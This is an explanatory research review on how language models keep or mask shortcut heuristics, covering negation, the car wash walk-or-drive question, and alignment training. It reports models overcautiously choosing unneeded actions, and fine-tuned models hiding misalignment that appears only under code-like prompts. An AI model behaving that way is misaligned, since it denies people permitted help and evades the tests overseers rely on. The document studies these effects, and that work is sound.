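The first term covers cases where the model knows the fact and reverses its answer. The second covers cases where it gets the fact wrong and ignores the "not", so its two mistakes cancel out.

| Hypothetical model | q | n | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.9 | 86% |

The formula equals 0.5 + 2(n − 0.5)(q − 0.5). When n is below 0.5, any gain in knowledge lowers the score, so a model can do worse on NeQA without getting worse at either skill.

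The four sizes of GPT-3 followed this pattern. From smallest to largest, they got 44%, 47%, 61% and 76% of the original questions right, but 54%, 54%, 36% and 33% of the negated ones. Zhang and colleagues took their 100 questions from sets on which larger models outperformed smaller ones before negation was added, which makes the decline steeper than it would be in a random sample.

To estimate n, they measured how accurately models told negated questions from the originals. An accuracy of 50% means n = 0, and 100% means n = 1. The table compares the formula's predictions with actual scores for four versions of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. OpenAI had further trained the last three on human preferences.

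| Model | Original questions | Telling the two kinds apart | NeQA, predicted | NeQA, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci | 76% | 53% | 27% | 33% |
| Text davinci | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| Text davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| Text davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

Zhang and colleagues meant the formula to explain the shape of the curves, not to predict exact scores, and it fails for davinci-v2. That model could nearly always tell when a question was negated, yet it scored 29 points lower than the formula predicted. A hint in the prompt raised its score from 56% to 88%, although the model had little room to get better at telling the questions apart. It seems to have detected the "not" all along without always using it. But detecting a word is easier than working out what it implies, so these results do not prove that the model had a complete mechanism for negation.

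Another result suggests that the association was pulling models toward the wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues put the tempting answer before the question, as in "Apple? iPhone is not made by", performance declined more sharply with model size. Solved examples without reasoning also made some models worse. Cohere's largest model fell from 38% to 8%, but reached 75% when the examples included reasoning.

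The frequency of negation in training data also matters. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences that ended with phrases such as "This does suggest it is good" or "This does not suggest it is bad". When 0.01% of the sentences contained "not", larger models did worse on negated sentences. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1%, larger models did better. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that small models have trouble learning rare tasks. But negation is not rare in ordinary text, since Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, cite an estimate that about 10% of sentences contain it. Perhaps training text seldom contains a "not" that rules out the word a model would otherwise rank as most likely.

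### "Not" changes the logits but often not the answer

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six models that had about 7 billion parameters each and no training in following instructions. They used 648 pairs of prompts, made by putting 162 questions into four sentence frames. In one pair, the first prompt begins "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the right answer is "frog". The second has "not" in place of "indeed", and the right answer is "dog".

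| Model | Positive prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | "Not" shifts logits the right way | Negated prompts correct, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

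The third column of percentages gives what Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity. Suppose the logit for "frog" is 6 higher than that for "dog" in the positive prompt and 1 higher in the negated one. The model still answers "frog" to the negated prompt, but "not" has moved its preference 5 logits in the right direction, so the pair counts as sensitive. All six models were sensitive on at least 95% of pairs but got only about half of the negated prompts right.

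Sensitivity counts any shift, however small, so a high sensitivity does not mean that the mechanism is strong. But a high sensitivity is hard to reconcile with the conjecture in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) that large models treat a negation word as a grammatical error and predict the rest of the text as if it were positive.

A stricter measure can make the same kind of model seem almost insensitive to meaning. Michaelov and Bergen tested 22 models on sentences such as "Most squirrels gather nuts" and "Few squirrels gather nails". The models tended to prefer "nuts" after both "most" and "few", and the larger ones did so more often. Michaelov and Bergen counted a model as sensitive only if it chose correctly after both words, which happened at most 5% of the time in their main experiment. They concluded that models take little account of "few". But a model would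 fail this test even if "few" greatly reduced its preference for "nuts" without reversing it.

People show a similar effect while they read. Michaelov and Bergen describe an experiment that measured the N400, a brain response that is weaker when a word is more expected. After "few farmers grow", the N400 was still weaker for "crops" than for "worms", although participants judged the sentence with "crops" less plausible. The word "few" affected the response, but not enough to reverse the difference between the two words.

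### Switching off late attention

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention heads in the later layers were promoting "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian". To test this, they changed what these heads could read at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The heads could draw information only from that position and from an empty marker at the start of the text, while the rest of the network kept running. Heads in these models already direct 64% to 80% of their attention to those two places, so the change is less drastic than it sounds.

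They applied the restriction from a chosen layer through the last and tried different starting layers. In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, starting at layer 17 worked best and raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The other models gained between 8 and 21 percentage points. Picking the best starting layer on the same prompts used to measure accuracy exaggerates these gains somewhat. This matters most for the two Qwen models, which had the smallest gains.

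Accuracy on positive prompts stayed close to its normal level, so the restriction did not simply destroy the models' knowledge of amphibians. It may still have done damage that does not show up in accuracy. If "frog" leads the other answers by a wide margin in a positive prompt, it can lose much of that margin and still be the top answer.

A second experiment separates the two mechanisms better. Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in only a few neighboring layers of Llama 3.1 at a time. Around layer 14, this sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so these layers must help to process the "not". Around layer 17, it increased accuracy, and in much later layers it had little effect. We would expect the same increase from switching off the heuristic in the hypothetical model A, where a correct rule and a heuristic push in opposite directions.

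The repair was partial, since even the best version of each model got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. The shortcut may also work through other parts of the network, or the correct mechanism may sometimes be too weak even when the shortcut doesn't counteract it.

### How a model represents "not an amphibian"

Zhou and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 and Mistral process a negated phrase:

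1. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4 of Llama 3.1, a probe at the end of that phrase can tell almost perfectly whether it is negated.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt.
3. Later layers turn this representation into specific answers.

In the second step, the output of the middle layers made words such as "solid" more probable for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The models therefore seem to work out what the negated phrase describes. To a lesser extent, they also make words related to the original phrase less probable.

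Another language model judged that the output promoted a suitable word for more than 80% of the prompts. This test was easy to pass, because it searched the top ten words in each of nine layers. But matches were most common at layer 14 of Llama 3.1, where restricting attention did the most damage, so two quite different methods identify the same layer.

The shortcut must come from pretraining, since these models had no later training. Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 and found that accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then partly recovered and leveled off. "The athlete near the bikes" produced a similar U-shaped curve within a single network. The model was sensitive to "not" early on, so the shortcut and some ability to process negation coexisted for most of training. But Zhou and colleagues did not switch off attention at the earlier checkpoints, so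 the heads that interfere in the finished model may not be the ones that caused the early drop.

These results cover one kind of negation in four sentence frames. They leave out words such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody", which models may process differently. In Zhang and colleagues' study, performance clearly declined with model size when "not" was added to questions, but showed no clear decline when questions were negated with "un-" or "cannot".

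### Whether larger models lose the shortcut

Zhou and colleagues tested models of similar size, so their results do not show what happens to the shortcut in a larger model that succeeds. Yoon, Lim and colleagues come closest to testing this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026). They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and counted how often a model that got the first right gave a different answer to the second.

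Gemma 3 changed its answer 39% of the time with 4 billion parameters, 47% with 12 billion and 63% with 27 billion. The rate rose with each increase in size on five of the six question sets. Recent commercial models did no better than the largest Gemma, with 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these failures may be helpful corrections of an apparent typo, because a person asked what is not the capital of Spain might also answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues had people check that the questions were clear, but did not report how people would answer them.

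The models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. This could explain why knowledge hurts performance on NeQA, since a stronger association needs a stronger correction.

Yoon and colleagues found signs of narrowing inside Gemma 3 12B. One attention head helps retrieve "Madrid" by attending to words such as "Spain". When adding "not" changed the model's answer, this head's attention to such words dropped from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated its answer despite the "not", attention dropped only from 38% to 17%. The retrieval mechanism was therefore less active where its answer would be wrong, but it did not switch off completely.

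This head and others like it explain only a small part of the failures. When Yoon and colleagues removed what five such heads took from these words, the model still repeated 95% of the answers it had repeated before. When they instead doubled the effect of "not" on 256 neurons that help change the answer, the model repeated only 59% of them. So the correction was evidently present in many of the failures but too weak.

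The correction also works partly by a heuristic. Those neurons tend to promote the same popular alternatives whatever the original answer was, such as Paris for questions about capitals. Promoting Paris helps when the question is about Spain, but would not help with "What is not the capital of France?" Models were much more likely to repeat the original answer if it was also the one they gave most often to negated questions of that type. Yoon and colleagues therefore put more weight than Zhou and colleagues do on suppressing the original answer, and less on working out what the negated phrase means. They used different questions and models with further training, so both accounts may be right about the models they describe.

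Yoon and colleagues tested the internals of models that included two sizes of Gemma 3. They took questions on which "not" had successfully changed the answer and reversed its effect on selected heads and neurons. The models went back to the answer they give without "not" in 60% of cases at 4 billion parameters and 56% at 12 billion. This shows that both models still relied on the correction. It doesn't show that a shortcut was still opposing it, because any model that knows the capital of Spain should say "Madrid" if the effect of "not" is undone, with or without a shortcut.

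A better test would switch off late attention in small and large models on negated prompts that they get right, and measure logits instead of accuracy. As with model A, switching it off should increase the right answer's lead if the shortcut is masked, but not if it has narrowed or vanished. Neither study ran this test across sizes. The results would also need careful interpretation, because Gupta and colleagues found that small models compensate for ablations more than large ones do. Masking is well supported in failing models of about 7 billion parameters but remains an open question in larger models that succeed.

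The shortcut seems unlikely to disappear completely, because associating "amphibian" with "frog" is useful whenever there is no "not". Training may also matter more than size. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models handled negation no better or even worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that, across 16 models answering moral dilemmas, size had only weak effects on how much negation destabilized the answers. On the paper's instability index, Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without. However, Gema and colleagues found no clear change in three reasoning models' accuracy on NeQA as the models reasoned for longer.

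Yoon and colleagues showed that training can correct many of the errors without making the model larger. They trained Gemma 3 12B to amplify the shift in logits that "not" already caused, with a larger shift when the model was more confident in its original answer. On held-out question sets, the share of changed answers rose from 47% to 85%, while accuracy on the original questions stayed at 37%. The shortcut may well have survived, because the method strengthens the correction without targeting the shortcut.

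Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers raised the share slightly further, to 87%, but partly by teaching the model a new heuristic of relying on a few stock answers. After training, the model changed its answer 95% of the time when the answer to avoid was not the usual stock answer, up from 53%, but only 19% of the time when it was, down from 34%.

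## The car wash question: a distance cue against an unstated constraint

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that a car wash was 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News. The chatbots were wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. Their answer fits a heuristic that short trips are better made on foot, which works for most errands but fails when the car itself has to make the trip.

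Later that month, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for the software company Opper in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Eleven correctly said to drive on the first attempt, but only five did so in all ten repetitions, and 33 never did. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were, while the older and cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% chose to drive. The short distance evidently misleads people too, perhaps because some answered in a hurry. Time pressure also makes scientists revert to intuitive answers.

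Some of the right answers were given for reasons unrelated to needing the car at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar model first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 meters. When the question was repeated ten times, the model made the same argument but concluded every time that the user should walk.

### Right answers from caution

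Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model can also answer "drive" because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. They therefore pair each question with one in which the constraint does not apply, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that accounts for where the car has to be will answer "walk" to the second question, but one that favors the safe answer will still answer "drive".

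Li, Zhang and colleagues combine the two results in a measure they call selectivity:

selectivity = P(constrained action when the constraint applies) − P(constrained action when it does not)

The constrained action is the one the hidden constraint requires, here driving. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always answers "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always answers "walk". On the original question alone, the model that always answers "drive" would score 100% and the one that always answers "walk" would score 0%.

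A learned cautious default can make a flawed heuristic look cured. Suppose further training makes a model favor driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. A short distance still pushes it toward walking as strongly as before, but the new preference outweighs that push, so the model gets the car wash question right. On a test made up only of such questions, the error would seem to be gone. But one heuristic would be masking another, and the model might now recommend driving to a mailbox across the street.

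### Varying the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether distance still matters once the constraint applies. They asked seven models with downloadable weights about a car wash and, for comparison, a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Each was placed at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. A model's score is the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", so a positive score favors walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "walk" over "drive" by about 2.7.

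In all seven models, scores for the car wash fell with distance much as scores for the coffee shop did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. The constraint lowered the scores by 2.0 to 10.1 points on average. If a model had narrowed the heuristic so that it no longer applied to the car wash, its scores there would have formed a flat line below zero.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
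|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

Only GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, preferred driving in all six wordings of the question at 100 meters. It was right because it has only a weak preference for walking, even for a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a modest effect from the constraint is enough to make it prefer driving. Its score still varied with distance, which fits masking better than narrowing. The margin is also small. In Wunderlich's test, where models had to give reasons and the distance was 50 meters, the same model said "drive" only once in ten attempts.

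Other cues gave similar results. In one scenario, a cheaper shop could not provide the service the customer needed. Five of the six models chose the suitable shop at every price, but their scores still followed a curve like the one for ordinary price comparisons. Price seems to have influenced these models somewhat, even though it never changed their answers.

However, a correlation compares only the shapes of two curves, so a nearly flat curve can match a steep one. The effect of the constraint also varied with distance. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the score by 8.8 points at 10 meters but by only 4.9 on average. The constraint therefore seems to have both opposed and weakened the influence of distance, which would be partial narrowing.

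Li, Zhang and colleagues stress that their claims are about behavior. The curves could come from two competing mechanisms, like those found for negation, or from a single calculation that weighs both facts.

### Which constraints models miss

The car wash is an example of what Li, Zhang and colleagues call a presence constraint, where something has to be at the destination. To find out how common such failures are, they wrote 500 prompts with five kinds of hidden constraint and gave them to 14 models. They then built a more careful test of 100 scenarios, each in two nearly identical versions. For example, one scenario involves moving a couch in one version and a lamp in the other.

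Five people judged each version, and a scenario was kept only if at least four of them agreed on the better action. The scenario based on the original car wash question did not pass these checks, so the final set includes the same kind of problem but not that question. Ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two options.

| Kind of constraint | Example | 500-prompt test, correct | 100 pairs, constrained action when needed | 100 pairs, constrained action when not needed |
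|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | A sofa is too heavy to carry | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire cannot be driven | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | A gas station does not repair tires | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

Models missed presence constraints far more often than other kinds, but they were about equally overcautious with every kind. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. In 19 scenarios from the larger test, accuracy also rose as the cue weakened, from 70% with a strong cue, such as a very short distance, to 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one.

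More parameters did not reliably help with presence constraints. In the 500-prompt test, accuracy on them rose from 43% in Qwen3-14B to 54% in Qwen3-32B, but it fell from 42% in GPT-OSS-20B to 32% in GPT-OSS-120B.

The paired test shows how much caution can make a model look better than it is. The table gives results for five of the ten models and for the people who judged the scenarios.

| | Constrained action when needed | Constrained action when not needed | Selectivity |
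|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly in every trial where the constraint applied, so an ordinary test would have ranked it first. It ranked fourth on selectivity because it also chose the constrained action in 18% of trials where nothing required it. Its usual answer changed correctly in 81 of the 100 scenarios, so it was not following a blanket rule. In the other 19, it usually chose the constrained action whether or not the constraint applied, so its correct answers there are not evidence that it took the constraint into account.

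Some of this caution may be reasonable, since a person might prefer to drive even with a lamp. The human raters also chose the constrained action 10% of the time when it was unnecessary. The rate for people in general is probably higher, because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test.

Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry, or the equivalent fact in other scenarios, raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the color of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. The model could evidently use these facts but often failed to supply them itself.

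### Inside two models

In a companion study, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the unstated constraint inside two models that often miss it. They trained probes to tell prompts with a constraint from prompts without one, and the probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the probes' outputs correlated only weakly (0.13 and 0.22) with how strongly the models favored the right answer.

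This suggests that the models encoded the constraint but made little use of it. But the scenarios came from the 500-prompt test, where the two versions of a question differ in length by about ten words on average. If the probes used those versions, they could have distinguished them partly by wording.

Li, Krishnan and Padman then tried to supply the missing information by changing each model's internal activity. They ran the model on a prompt that stated the constraint, copied its activity at the last position of one layer, and inserted the copy into the same model as it read a prompt that left the constraint unstated. In Qwen3-14B, the right answer's average lead grew from 1.4 to 7.8 points on the log-probability scale. In GPT-OSS-20B, the lead changed by less than 0.1.

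The effect of the copied activity depended on the question. In prompts without a constraint, it reduced the right answer's lead by only 0.8. If the activity had contained the answer itself rather than the constraint, it should have pushed Qwen3-14B strongly toward the constrained action in those prompts too. The result is good evidence that Qwen3-14B can use information about the constraint when that information is strong enough. The failure in GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret, because the relevant information may be spread across several layers or positions.

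### Prompts and thinking time

If models already have the relevant knowledge, a better prompt might be enough to make them use it. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions, with the distance set at 100 meters. Given the question alone, the model never gave the correct answer, which is to drive. When told that the user's car was parked in the driveway, it was right 30% of the time. An instruction to write out the situation, task, action and result raised this to 85%, and a prompt that combined these elements with further background reached 100%.

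In the condition with 85% accuracy, the model described the task mainly in terms of the car in all 17 correct answers and focused on the person in the three wrong ones. Writing down the goal may therefore have made the model consider where the car had to be. But Jo did not include a question where walking was the right answer, so the prompt might partly have biased the model toward driving.

The improvement also depends on the surrounding text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts with this kind of instruction alone. When the same instruction was part of a long prompt for a commercial product, accuracy fell to between 0% and 30%, which shows that the instruction had suppressed the tendency to say "walk" without removing it.

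Li, Zhang and colleagues tested three prompts on their 100 pairs, where added caution would not count as an improvement. They instructed four models to think step by step, list what the goal requires, or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Listing requirements left GPT-5.4's accuracy almost unchanged when the constraint applied but made it choose the constrained action 5 percentage points more often when the constraint did not apply.

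Li, Krishnan and Padman report much more harm from similar prompts. Across ten models, average accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points when the constraint applied but fell by more than 40 points when it did not. Extended thinking seemed to have a similar effect whatever the token budget. Without a constraint, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 60% to below 5%.

These figures are hard to trust, although longer thinking can reduce accuracy, as Gema and colleagues found on problems containing irrelevant numbers. One of the accuracies reported for Claude Opus 4.6 is negative, which is impossible. DeepSeek R1 has no adjustable thinking budget, so the requested budgets had no effect on it. Yet its reported accuracy without a constraint fell from 76% to 20% or less in this experiment, so something other than thinking time must have changed.

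The scoring may be partly to blame. Li, Krishnan and Padman had another language model grade every answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues checked this kind of grading and found that a grader told about the constraint marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the constraint did not apply. They avoided this problem in their own paired test by reading the chosen option directly. That test included a fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that something important was missing, and 14 of the 16 combinations changed the rate of unnecessary caution by less than 5 points.

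The two studies also report different results for the models without special prompts, because they used different versions of the scenarios and different scoring. Li, Krishnan and Padman report that Claude Opus 4.6 was 89% accurate with the constraint and 60% accurate without it, while Li, Zhang and colleagues report 100% and 82%. Both find that the model errs toward caution, but Li, Zhang and colleagues used better-matched questions and more reliable scoring.

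### A theory of shortcut priors

The heuristic may be strong because of what is common in training text. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a prompt activates competing cues, each tied to a task. In the car wash question, "50 meters" suggests choosing a convenient way to travel, while "car wash" suggests working out what washing a car requires. A model favors the pairing of cue and task that was more frequent in its training data. In simplified form, their result is

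P(walk) / P(drive) ≈ (frequency of the distance pairing / frequency of the car wash pairing) × c

where c compares how confidently each pairing leads to its answer. If both are equally confident and the distance pairing is 20 times as frequent, the model favors walking by 20 to 1.

The basic version relies mainly on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two cues. The distance experiment counts against this assumption, because the constraint did change the odds. Hu and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which the prompt can change the odds by a limited factor and the shortcut wins if its initial advantage is larger. This fits the experiment better. At 10 meters, Qwen3-32B favored walking by about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee shop and 130 to 1 for the car wash. The constraint cut the odds by a factor of about 33, which was not enough to overcome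 the preference for walking.

Hu and colleagues tested four models on 500 everyday questions in which a tempting action conflicts with a practical requirement. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is behavioral and that they did not measure how often the relevant pairings occur in training data. In a separate test, models chose which of two scientists fitted a description and made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. So a general preference for frequent names cannot explain those mistakes, though more specific associations still might.

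If the theory is right, adding parameters without changing the training text would not remove the imbalance. A model could still learn how the two cues interact from texts that contain both. The viral question has produced many such texts, so later models may answer it correctly while still relying on the heuristic in other questions.

### Newer models

Opper's later polls suggest that even the original question still divides models. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In a smaller poll by Opper, GPT-5.5 answered "walk", although it noted that needing the car there would be a reason to drive. When Opper asked a nearly identical question, Grok 4.3 answered "walk" and Claude Fable 5 answered "drive", calling the question "a fun little logic trap". These are single answers, and Claude Fable 5's remark could reflect either sound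 reasoning or familiarity with the puzzle.

New questions make a better test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot succeed but contain numbers that suggest a calculation, such as requests that involve using a lighter 50 meters underwater or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. Models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers, much as they did with stronger cues in the 500-prompt test.

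Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had already failed, so these rates do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. They also did not include matching requests that could succeed. A model that readily objects to any unusual plan would therefore do well, just as one that always recommends driving does well on the car wash question.

Models often went along with a request even after noticing the problem. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, pointed out the problem but still complied in 44% of cases, and declined in only 27%. When Wu and colleagues took cases of this kind and asked about the underlying fact without the original task, models could often state it correctly. This confirms that they had the knowledge, though by definition they had already shown some awareness of the problem in those cases.

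DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model in Li, Zhang and colleagues' paired test, but here it identified the problem and declined in only 14.4% of cases. The requests were harder, and the format may also have contributed. In the paired test, the right action was one of two options given, whereas here the model had to question the request without being offered an alternative.

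## Alignment training: behavior corrected in some contexts and not in others

After pretraining, developers use alignment training to make a language model helpful and stop it from doing harm. The behavior they want to correct is not always a heuristic, because an insult or an act of sabotage need not be the right response in any common case. The correction also comes from this training, not from more parameters.

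Researchers can use alignment training to test directly whether a model can lose a behavior in some contexts and keep it in others, because they can examine the same model before and after the correction.

### Toxic text in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 learns to produce less toxic text. The researchers trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two continuations of the same text and makes the preferred one more probable and the other less. Each of their 24,576 pairs contained an ordinary and a toxic continuation of a sentence from Wikipedia. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and it became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

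Lee and colleagues had already found neurons that raise the logits of swear words and insults when the network's activity matches certain patterns. DPO hardly changed these neurons or any other part of the network. The parameters of each part before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two lists of numbers are exactly proportional. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the network's activity away from the patterns that activate these neurons.

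Lee and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text but bypasses it. They confirmed this by altering the trained model's internals, which returned its toxicity score to 0.458. Because the neurons that push toward insults did so less after training, the bypass is closer to narrowing than to masking.

However, the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the improvement. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 and three larger models. Then, in each original model, they changed only the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity, setting each neuron's activity to its average after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by bypassing these neurons, this change should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

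| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | All neurons that moved away from toxicity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma 2. The rest comes from small shifts across all the neurons that Yang and colleagues examined. Slightly more than half of these neurons moved the network's activity away from toxicity and the others moved it toward toxicity, with a net reduction. Among those that moved it away, some promoted toxic words less than before, while others opposed them more. The stronger opposition looks like masking, so DPO seems to both weaken the old mechanism and outweigh it.

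The last column of the table is less informative than it looks, because Yang and colleagues picked neurons that had moved away from toxicity and left out those that had moved toward it, which made a large combined effect likely. Their objection concerns where the correction comes from and does not suggest that the toxic neurons disappeared. In all four models, those neurons' parameters barely changed.

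### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning adds a small transformation on top of an unwanted ability, deletes it, or strengthens another ability that the model then uses instead. To know the models' original abilities exactly, they wrote abilities directly into the parameters of some small transformers and trained others on artificial languages.

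In one experiment, a model that could count one letter in a string was fine-tuned to count another. If every string in the fine-tuning data has exactly three more b's than a's, the model can still count the a's and then add 3. This gives the right number of b's in those strings but the wrong number in most others. Jain and colleagues call this kind of added step a wrapper, and they could often trace it to a few components in the later half of the network.

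Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. A probe could still read the answers the original model would have given, and the old ability returned after very little further training, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had deleted it. Models trained on simple children's stories gave similar results. They warn that developers could therefore accidentally remove a safety correction when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose.

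These experiments used training that limits how much the model changes. In the fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues studied, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. DPO also penalizes a model for departing too far from its original predictions, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why they found tiny changes throughout the model instead of a wrapper in the later layers. Both methods are meant to preserve what the model has already learned, so it is not surprising that they preserve unwanted abilities too. Stronger training might remove more of those abilities, with some damage to the rest of the model.

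### Misalignment that remains in familiar contexts

Misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what developers intend, such as deception or sabotage. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that it can spread beyond the narrow task a model is trained on. Models they fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Other researchers proposed ways to prevent or repair this, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three of them in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

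The first remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on various mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, both as ordinary prompts and in a format that resembled the coding data.

| Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Code-like prompts, 20% insecure code | Code-like prompts, 90% insecure code |
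|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The figures for ordinary prompts hold for every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, so a standard test would have missed nearly all of the misalignment. Some misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The average rate under code-like prompts rose with the share of insecure code, although for some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

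The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. With 20% harmful recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when three of the questions had a maritime theme, between 1.4% and 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The trained model was also as accurate as the original on a standard test of truthfulness.

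The second remedy is to train on good examples after the bad ones. Even after training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt resembled the coding data. This remedy is a closer parallel to a learner outgrowing a heuristic than mixing the data is, because the model first misbehaved widely and then improved. With mixed data, the wide misbehavior may never have developed.

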